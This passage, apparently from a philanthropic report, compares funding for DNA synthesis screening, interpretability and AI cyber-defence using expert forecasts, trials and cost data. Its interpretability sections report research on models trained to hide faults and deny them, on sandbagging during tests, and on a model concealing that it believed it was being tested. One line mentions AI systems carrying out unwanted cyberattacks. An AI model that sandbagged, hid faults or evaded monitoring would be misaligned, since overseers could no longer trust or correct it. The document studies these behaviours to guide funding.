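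Other experts favour the same combination without giving numbers. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed on the value of "layered defenses", including model safeguards, synthesis screening, monitoring and preparedness. One specialist in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* suspects that strict screening of DNA orders could be more effective than regulating AI. Such opinions help a funder decide which options to consider, but the funder can't tell from them whether the next $100 million should go to screening or something else.

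### How much of the reduction comes from screening

Our foundation is considering a grant for screening alone, but the institute's memo estimates only the combined effect of screening and model safeguards, which is to lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Screening would remove another 0.6 percentage points if the safeguards alone lowered the risk to 1%, but only 0.1 points if they lowered it to 0.5%. Without better information, an analyst could assume that the two measures are equally strong and work independently. Each would then cut the risk by 43%, whether or not the other was in place, so screening would remove 0.54 points by itself and 0.31 points if the safeguards were already in place.

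The model safeguards would probably achieve less than the scenario assumes, because it requires every advanced model to be closed. According to the LessWrong post, openly downloadable models can probably already give experts useful help with biological weapons. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can train away its refusals, so screening is probably worth more than 0.31 points.

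Screening's value also depends on who the attackers are. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from individuals and very small groups by multiplying six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid being stopped
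- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He did this separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. This gave a yearly epidemic risk of 0.15%, rising to 1.05% if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack.

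Righetti expects biologists with doctorates to get past screening more easily because they can give a supplier a plausible reason for an order. On his figures, they account for roughly 70% of attacks today. If AI could coach everyone else, the biologists' share would fall to about 18%, mainly because many more graduates could make a virus. If mandatory screening halved the success rate of everyone except the biologists, it would prevent about 15% of attacks today and about 40% in the AI scenario, according to a rough recalculation from Righetti's inputs. The halving is hypothetical, but any equal percentage reduction in non-biologists' success rate would prevent nearly three times as large a share of attacks in the AI scenario as it would today.

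Experts disagree about how hard it is to obtain the DNA for a dangerous influenza strain today. In the institute's survey, the median expert thought that only about 10% of science graduates could do so, even without compulsory screening. Righetti notes that many other experts gave far higher figures, and that some of them cited private tests of suppliers.

### How accurate the forecasters were

Nobody can yet check a forecast about epidemics in 2028, but another forecast by the same people can already be checked. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. According to the LessWrong post, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms.

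The institute next asked forecasters about AI's practical help to beginners in the laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site was running a randomised trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with AI models and others with only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many beginners would complete all three main tasks.

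| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected AI to help, but of the 153 participants, about four succeeded with AI and about five without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, though they do show that the forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 20 people would have succeeded with it.

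Forecasters in the 2025 study thus expected progress on a written test to be much slower than it was, while those in the follow-up expected AI to be much more useful in a laboratory than it was. These errors do not cancel out, because they would mislead a funder about different things. A funder who trusted the first forecast would have thought there were five years left to prepare, and one who trusted the second would have thought AI had already more than doubled the number of capable beginners. Forecasters may have made both mistakes because they understood the individual capabilities poorly, or because test scores are a weaker guide to practical ability than most people assumed.

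Parry and colleagues are cautious about favoring superforecasters over virologists, because the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest more than 75% of the time. That is some evidence for giving superforecasters more weight, but from a single trial in which low guesses happened to be right. Forecasters who habitually doubt new technology would have done well in this trial but badly on the virology test.

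The follow-up also casts doubt on the 1.5% figure. That forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists, which o3 had done by the time of the second survey. Yet the new panel's median forecast before seeing the trial results was again 0.3%. The second panel had different members and a larger share of superforecasters, but those differences can't easily explain a fivefold gap. More probably, people who imagined AI passing the test in 2025 also imagined much else changing with it, whereas the second panel could see how little had changed. A funder who raised the baseline risk to 1.5% when o3's result came out would have used a figure five times the second panel's median.

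### How far the forecasters disagree

The median answer in the follow-up was 0.3%, but the answers varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately also disagreed, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Suppose that a $100 million grant would remove a tenth of this risk for ten years, and that the average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's model. The grant would avert a death for about $4,000 if the yearly risk is 1%, about $13,000 if it is 0.3%, and $800,000 if it is 0.005%. The disagreement among experts would not affect a government that values a statistical life at $10 million, because it would approve the grant at all three risk levels. It would affect a philanthropist who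 could save lives for $5,000 each through a global health charity, because they would approve the grant only if the risk is 1%.

The median is also the wrong average for this purpose. Expected deaths are proportional to the probability of an epidemic, so a funder who finds all the forecasters equally credible should use the mean of their probabilities. The quartiles imply that the mean was at least 0.33%, but it would be nearly 0.8% if just one forecaster in twenty had answered 10%. Righetti's estimates have a similar problem. The report gives the baseline risk as 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000, but 2,000 is the median of the simulations. Because the range is so lopsided, the mean is probably about four times as high. An estimate of benefit per dollar should use the mean, even though it depends largely on a few extreme simulations.

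Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, at 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. This agreement is only weak support for Righetti's estimates, because the reviewers had already seen them in a draft. Their answers are more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Their low and high estimates differed by a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to carry out an attack, 100 for the yearly risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

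The weakest input is the number of people who would try. Rose Hadshar, who did some of the analysis for Righetti's report, built a database of past cases and found about two comparable ones among science graduates. Righetti treated this as two in 30 years, or about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. An estimate based on attempts to assassinate American presidents was about 0.1 per million, while some answers in the institute's survey were as high as 100. Righetti thinks government agencies with access to private information might be able to narrow this range, which more laboratory trials would not do. A funder who wants a better baseline may therefore have to work with those agencies.

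After learning the trial results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed, but this is a poor measure of how much the forecasters had learned, because they had also seen one another's answers and some may have moved towards the group.

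The forecasts may be more useful for showing how risk depends on something researchers can measure. Parry and colleagues asked what the yearly epidemic risk would be if a later trial found more beginners succeeding in the laboratory with AI. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of beginners succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each additional percentage point of success therefore adds about 0.02 percentage points to the forecast risk. A funder can use the next trial's result to update the baseline without running another survey, though the slope still rests on forecasters' opinions.

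The same answers suggest that most of the present risk has little to do with AI-assisted beginners. Extending the line down to zero successes still leaves a risk of about 0.2%, compared with 0.3% today. This remainder could include accidental laboratory releases, which the institute counts as human-caused, and attacks by skilled people who don't need AI. Screening might stop some of the attackers but would do little about accidents in laboratories that order DNA legitimately. An analyst who applied the 68% reduction from the influenza scenario to the whole 0.3% would therefore overstate the benefit of screening and safeguards, because some of that risk comes from accidents they cannot affect.

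Forecasters expect beginners to improve slowly. Their median forecast was that 7% would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. That would raise the epidemic risk only to about 0.4%, far below the 1.25% in the scenario where safeguards greatly reduced risk. These forecasts stay close to the last result, though, and forecasts for the virology test were badly wrong about the speed of progress. If the slow forecasts are right, much of screening's value against AI-assisted attacks is protection in case progress is faster than the median forecast.

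None of these surveys asked what a grant would achieve. The experts estimated the risk in a world where major economies already require screening, so a funder has to estimate how much its money would raise the chance of such a law. If $100 million raised that chance by five percentage points, the expected reduction in risk would be one twentieth of the forecast reduction. Programmes that persuade suppliers to screen voluntarily differ even more from the scenario the experts considered.

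### Interpretability, loss of control and cyber-defence

The *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) covers technical AI research more broadly. It asked 53 specialists to rate research areas on importance and on tractability, meaning how much progress more work would bring. Each specialist rated only some of the 105 areas. Six of the ten most promising approaches were ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. All the areas concerning groups of interacting AI systems ranked in the top 30.

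IAPS does not include interpretability among the priorities it highlights in its summary. That counts slightly against interpretability, but an area outside the top ten could rank 11th or 100th. Some of the rated areas also overlap with interpretability, which makes them hard to compare. For instance, tests for deception were among the favoured areas, and one purpose of interpretability is to provide a better test for deception.

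Even a complete ranking would be hard to use in a cost-effectiveness estimate. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, objects to scoring systems of this kind because an option with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as valuable. On a five-point scale, the most important area might do a hundred times as much good as one that scores 3. The ratings also leave out cost and how much others already spend, both of which can change the order.

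Based on the survey, IAPS recommends that a funder with less than $10 million and two years support tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for supervising AI systems, and ways of monitoring groups of them. The specialists also rated several security problems high on importance but low on tractability, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. IAPS says these areas need larger investments of time and research. The low tractability ratings may therefore partly reflect the small budgets that raters had in mind, and a foundation with $100 million could reasonably reconsider these problems.

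Estimates of the probability of losing control over AI differ even more than those for epidemics. Jones used a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, while Gan's main example started from a 75% chance of losing control, which is a broader event. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked the same 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about several threats to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. For a funder who counts only extinction, this ordering favours work on AI itself over DNA screening. But the forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. They also cover only the baseline risk, and a large risk that research can barely reduce may be a worse target than a smaller one with a known remedy.

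Funders could make more use of expert forecasts in cyber-defence, where losses occur every year. An analyst can ask experts to forecast next year's losses with and without a programme, then score the answers a year later. After a few rounds, a funder would know which forecasters to trust. Forecasts of loss of control over AI cannot be checked this way, so a panel could be wrong by a factor of ten for many years before anyone found out.

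### Putting a price on a basis point

Funders of existential risk work have also tried to estimate how much they would pay to reduce the risk by one basis point. NunoSempere collected several of these estimates and added three more. The charity evaluator SoGive commissioned this work a few years before it appeared, so it predates the recent growth in funding.

| Basis of the figure | Dollars per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion |
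|---|---|---|
| All existing funds spent to remove all existential risk | $5.4 million | 185 |
| Estimated record of AI safety researchers | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 0.8 to 560 |
| One forum contributor's "gut feeling" about available grants | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 |
| Illustration by the research group Rethink Priorities | $133 million to $333 million | 3 to 7.5 |
| The largest project humanity could mount, spent to remove all risk | $3 billion | 0.3 |
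| What it would cost to save as many lives in global health | $3.5 billion | 0.3 |
| Open Philanthropy's figure for beating global health grants | $20 billion | 0.05 |

(NunoSempere gives the Rethink Priorities figure as $1.6 million to $4 million. But the example is a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price must be the one in the table.)

The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The two at the bottom are the most a funder should pay before switching to global health. Like the value of a statistical life, they set a maximum price without showing whether anything is available for less. NunoSempere's $3 billion is also an upper limit, found by dividing the cost of employing tens of millions of people for decades by the 10,000 basis points in a 100% risk of catastrophe. The $5.4 million figure is a price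 at which NunoSempere thinks funders should be eager to buy, found by dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk by the size of that risk. NunoSempere suspects that people have overvalued projects by confusing such measures. Someone who values a good pair of headphones at $6,000 still has no reason to pay that much when an excellent pair costs less than $500.

Only the row on AI safety researchers contains an estimate of what spending has achieved. NunoSempere assumed that the whole community had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and divided the community's cost by that reduction. The community's size, pay and length of service are at least roughly known, but the risk reduction is a guess that spans a factor of 200, the same as the middle half of the epidemic forecasts, and it accounts for most of the range in the result. SoGive thought the true reduction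 could be higher still, while NunoSempere mentions that the community may have done net harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. The estimate is also an average over past work, so it would not give the return on another $100 million for interpretability even if the guess were right.

A funder also cannot convert the epidemic forecasts directly into this unit, because humanity would recover from nearly all such epidemics. Comparing screening with interpretability in basis points would require estimating how often a human-caused epidemic would end in extinction or permanent collapse. That probability is far smaller than any in the institute's surveys, and forecasters have even less experience judging it.

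The amount a funder should readily pay to reduce risk by one basis point also rises as more money becomes available. If funders had $50 billion for existential risk and the total risk were 10%, or 1,000 basis points, they would have $50 million per basis point. That is about nine times NunoSempere's figure, so a project that a funder rightly rejected when money was scarce could now be worth supporting, even if its estimated effect had not changed.

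## Experiments on interpretability, biology assistance and automated bug-finding

An experiment showed that AI helped beginners in the laboratory far less than forecasters had expected. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran controlled tests relevant to all three of our foundation's proposals. The interpretability tests measure how often investigators find a hidden fault in an AI model, and the cyber-defence tests measure how often AI finds and repairs a flaw in software. The biology tests measure the threat, which helps a funder estimate the baseline risk, but they don't measure how well synthesis screening works.

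### Finding hidden behaviour in AI models

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and investigators try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these games, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. The 14 faults included flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The team used two methods to plant each fault and two to train the model to deny it, which produced four versions per fault. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

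Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the fault 35.5% of the time. In the most useful tools, a second AI wrote many varied prompts, collected the model's responses and passed them all to the agent. These tools needed no access to the model's internals. The best version raised the success rate to 58.0%, and two others exceeded 50%.

Five other tools read or altered the model's internal activity. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best output-only tool reached 86.6%. On models that had learned their fault from example conversations, the five tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did nearly four percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

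These averages include one tool that made the agent's results noticeably worse. It pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The two best internal tools each beat plain conversation on eight of the 14 faults. In one set of runs, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into recognisable features, drew the agent's attention to AI regulation. The agent discovered the model's bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs with this tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it and 15 of 16 with two of the output-only tools.

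A funder needs to know how much access to a model's internals adds for a developer that already uses the best cheap tools. AuditBench didn't measure this, because the agent received only one extra tool at a time. Access to internals would help only if it revealed faults that the cheap tools miss, in which case it could help a lot. Testing the tools in combination would show how much it adds.

AuditBench also had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. False alarms were the main problem in a game for human investigators described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means that a model hides its abilities during tests and so appears less dangerous than it is. A team led from the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits to confuse the investigators. In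 160 person-hours, the investigators classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the scores are weak evidence about error rates. The results for individual methods are more informative. Across many tests, detectors based on internal activity identified one of the sandbagging models much better than methods based on its answers did. But the harmless habits also set off the detectors, and the investigators found the readings hard to trust.

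Retraining worked better, with every sandbagging model showing its full ability after training on a single correct answer to a test question. Some harmless models improved too, so retraining could not reliably identify which models had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's ability could retrain it and test it again. For this problem, a cheap remedy may therefore provide much of what a funder hopes to get from interpretability, although Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging that arises by itself could be harder to remove than sandbagging that researchers have deliberately introduced.

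A high rate of false alarms would also make developers less likely to act on a warning. Suppose 1 in 20 models is dangerous, and a test flags half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. Among 200 models, it would flag 5 of the 10 dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. About four in five alarms would then be false, which would give a company under commercial pressure a defensible reason to ignore them.

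### Do the results carry over to faults nobody planted?

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals, because the narrow training used to plant them changes only a small, recognisable part of the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested three internal tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. An AI investigator searched models' answers, mostly to real users' requests, for anything unexpected, then edited the requests to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misstated what a short piece of code would do. After the investigator replaced two misleading names in the code with neutral ones, the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

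Another AI agent then had to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some runs it could also consult one of the internal tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predicting agents from three companies, even after another AI spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour. But the researchers checked one tool's output for explicit links between the two, and found them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

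That tool was the natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Three months earlier, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had reported that agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model performed better with the tool than without it. Anthropic also used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

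The two findings are compatible. An investigator looking for a hidden fault may need only a hint of a suspicious theme to follow up with ordinary questioning, but the agent has to know what caused a particular answer to predict the effect of an edit. Current tools seem better at providing hints than at identifying causes, so they may help a developer notice a problem without showing how to correct it.

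The negative result is more credible because the researchers who reported it had helped invent two of the three tools. But the evidence comes from a small group. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote all four studies, and only Taylor's was led from outside the company's research programmes.

### What the leading teams now work on

Two leading company interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues. The team now chooses practical safety problems and measures its progress on them. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. This advice fits the AuditBench results well.

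Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, methods that rely on a model's outputs will miss more and could lose the advantage they had in AuditBench. The AuditBench results came from a 2024 model, so a funder shouldn't assume that the ranking of tools will hold for the models of 2028.

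The interpretability experiments help estimate the probability of success and the relative reduction. If success means producing a tool that auditors find useful, the probability is already high, since Anthropic has used one before a release. The relative reduction looks much less promising. Compared with an agent that could only hold a conversation, internal tools raised detection on AuditBench by about seven percentage points under the most favourable conditions and not at all under the least favourable.

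The change in priorities also affects the counterfactual share. AI companies are willing to pay for practical tools. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, a startup that built the sparse autoencoders used in AuditBench. A philanthropic grant would therefore probably add less if it funded similar tools than if it funded the long-term research that the company teams have cut back. But those teams cut it back partly because they thought other work was more useful, so the long-term research may be less likely to succeed.

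### Written answers and laboratory work

The trial whose results the forecasters misjudged is the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human teachers. The staff who judged their work did not know which group had produced it.

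The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three, but AI seemed to help with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

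The researchers calculated that, with so few participants finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completing the three tasks. To use more of the data, they combined results from all five tasks, including two outside the main sequence. This analysis suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or with more than a doubling.

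Written tests give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of difficult biology problems, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who could program, did longer computing tasks either with AI or without it.

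Both results can be right, because a written question needs only one correct answer, while someone making a virus has to get every stage right. In the laboratory, AI helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the participants managed without it. It was much less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better results at an easy stage barely raise the final success rate if nearly everyone still fails at a hard one.

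Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples sterile or recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. In a written test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms. A beginner at the bench must notice that something has gone wrong, work out how to ask about it, and judge whether the answer makes sense.

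Novices had trouble using AI well even on written tasks. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, though people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. The gap between written and laboratory results may narrow as users learn.

The figure of 4.16 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it is a ratio and a low starting score can make a ratio large. For example, a novice who goes from 5% to 20% has quadrupled their score but still gets most answers wrong. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

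### What the biology results do to the estimate

The trial helps estimate the baseline risk because it informs the share of people who could make a virus. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had earlier put the yearly epidemic risk at 0.15%, with most attacks coming from biologists with doctorates. The trial's central estimate is that AI makes success on the three main tasks together 1.32 times as likely. If AI improved everyone else's chances by that much and did not help these biologists, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.16%. At the upper end of the estimate, 2.35 times, it would rise to about 0.21%. Both figures are far below Righetti's estimate of 1.05% for a future with much more helpful AI.

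A funder should treat these as figures for mid-2025 AI. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst case. The trial also included no trained biologists, the group that accounts for most of Righetti's estimate.

The researchers supplied all the materials, including the DNA, so the trial cannot show how much harder the work becomes when screening leads a supplier to refuse an order. A larger trial of the same kind would not show it either.

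The written study also gives some evidence about the models' safeguards, the other barrier an attacker faces. Of its participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. In the earlier two-barrier example, screening added only 0.09 percentage points of protection because safeguards had already stopped 90% of attackers. If safeguards stopped only half, screening would add 0.45 points. But participants were answering test questions, and someone openly asking for help with an attack might have more difficulty.

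### Finding and repairing software flaws

The main controlled test in cyber-defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, where their systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *SoK*. The systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, including some that hospitals and other essential services rely on. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand and modelled on past mistakes, so that the AI models could not have memorised the answers. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave. A repair counted only if it removed the flaw and left the program working.

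The seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. A flaw counted as found or repaired if any one system found or repaired it, so a hospital that installed only one should expect lower rates.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 repairs, all for Java programs. The systems found six real flaws in programs written in C, an older language common in basic infrastructure, but repaired none of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 68% repair rate for planted flaws may be too high for some of the software that matters most.

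DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful submission, which could be a repair, a proof that a flaw exists, or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. It puts total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws repaired, or 55 times the advertised figure. Including the 11 repairs to real flaws lowers it to about $6,600 per repair.

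Even this figure is only a rough guide to what a funder would pay. The seven systems duplicated much of one another's work, so a single good one could be cheaper. The total also excludes two years of development and the prize money, which was $8.5 million for the top three teams alone. But DARPA required the finalists to release their software for free, so a new user doesn't have to pay for development again. The lower cost, which excludes development, is therefore closer to the right one for estimating the marginal return on another grant.

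Running such a system on ordinary software would take extra work, because the organisers supplied the small programs that fed inputs into the software under test, and somebody has to write these where they don't exist. A team also lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, whereas a volunteer who maintains free software might stop reading reports with that error rate.

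DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million to work on important software outside the competition and tracked how they dealt with its maintainers. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. If DARPA paid out the full $1.4 million, it spent about $17,000 per flaw. This is twice the cost per repair in the final, though the two amounts cover different things, and flaws in live software are worth more than planted ones.

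For cyber-defence, a funder has good evidence on the probability of success and some evidence on cost. The relative reduction in risk is harder to estimate, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and defenders repair seven. If attackers have a 5% chance of discovering each flaw in a year, the chance that they find at least one falls from 40% to 14%, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. But if AI raises their chance of discovering each flaw to 30%, the same repairs lower the risk from 97% to 66%, a reduction of only a third.

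Fixing most of the flaws therefore becomes less useful as attackers improve, unless defenders improve too. Some attackers may be AI systems. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real people and systems.

### From a test result to less risk

A tool that works in a test reduces risk only if people use it where the danger is and act on what it finds. Some of the benefit must also remain after attackers, or the model itself, adapt. An analyst can account for these conditions by multiplying the measured effect by a factor for each. For example, AuditBench found seven percentage points of extra detection. If developers inspect half of the dangerous models and act on half of the warnings, and half of the benefit remains as models change, the relative reduction in risk is 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.9%. A funder who had assumed that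 interpretability would remove a fifth of the risk would have to divide that estimate by more than 20. The three factors of one half are guesses, and none of these experiments measured them.

AuditBench provides some evidence on adaptation. Stronger training against confession turned the small benefit of internal tools into a small loss, even though that training targeted what the models said and not the tools. Training a model until the warnings from the internal tools stopped might produce a worse result, because the model could learn to hide the signs of a fault without the fault being removed.

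People can also adapt. The beginners in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, worked alone, and could not study at home. A determined attacker could take years and recruit someone with experience, so the low completion rate may understate the threat. Likewise, a customer refused by one DNA supplier can try another.

Automated bug-finding competitions award points as soon as a team repairs a flaw that the organisers planted, but real attackers can adapt to a repair. If they lose one way into a hospital's network, they can attack another program or steal an employee's password. To measure the reduction in risk, a funder would have to compare successful attacks on protected and unprotected hospitals, allowing for attackers who switch targets.

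## Field data on costs, coverage and losses

DNA suppliers already screen orders, companies patch their software, and at least one AI company inspects its models' internals before release. The records of this work vary greatly in quality. A funder can find good figures on what screening costs but poor ones on how many suppliers do it. Official reports have recorded cyber losses for years, though a few disasters account for much of the damage. The only records on interpretability are accounts of how developers have used it.

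### What screening costs

When a company screens an order for synthetic DNA, checking the customer costs more than checking the sequence. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, quote earlier estimates for gene-length orders, those above 200 base pairs (the units that make up DNA). Averaged over all such orders, the sequence check costs £0.10 and the customer check £0.95. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The two checks together therefore add about 1–2% to the price.

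The cost is concentrated in the few orders that the software flags. Checking the customer for a flagged order costs £73, which can be more than the DNA itself. Dividing £0.95 by £73 suggests that suppliers flag about 1.3% of orders, which is within the 0.5% to 4% range that compliance specialists predicted for RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). RAND assumes €100 per flagged order but notes that some companies cite $20 for a customer check.

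AI may make these checks cheaper. In a test on 41 customer profiles, Acelas and colleagues found that a manual check cost $14.04, while a check in which an AI model gathered the information and a person made the decision cost $1.18 and was about as accurate. Neither figure includes writing to the customer afterwards, which may be the slowest part. Two of the researchers did the manual checks, and one of them builds compliance software for a living, so an independent trial at a working supplier would be useful.

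Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed suppliers and their customers for *Competitive Compliance*, and nearly all said the biggest cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough. Free screening software already exists, so a grant to develop more of it may achieve little, while an agreed list of dangerous sequences would help every supplier. Donors helped start a consortium that is compiling such a list. It has classified more than 1.1 million sequences, and its industry members now pay part of the cost.

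### How much of the market screens

Gene synthesis screening is usually estimated to cover 80% of the market. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, has long claimed about that share of the world market. RAND traced the figure to 2009 and describes it as unverified. Hovde and colleagues, who argue for compulsory screening, report an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. That estimate may only restate the 80% figure, in which case it adds no evidence.

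Counting companies gives a very different impression. RAND cites a map of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. Nobody has established whether the other 915 screen, so the share that does could be anywhere from 7% to 98%.

The two figures are consistent because a few suppliers are very large. Five companies, all members of the consortium, take roughly 45–50% of the world's gene-synthesis revenue. If they keep their promise, they alone cover about half the market by value. Market share is the right measure for the risk from a careless customer who orders from a well-known supplier, but the number of small firms matters more for the risk from someone looking for a supplier that makes no checks.

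Suppliers that screen are more willing to talk about it, so surveys don't settle the question. Kane and Parker contacted 56 suppliers and other organisations for *Screening State of Play* (2024) and got usable answers from 18. Fourteen of those 18 were consortium members, and another was the consortium itself.

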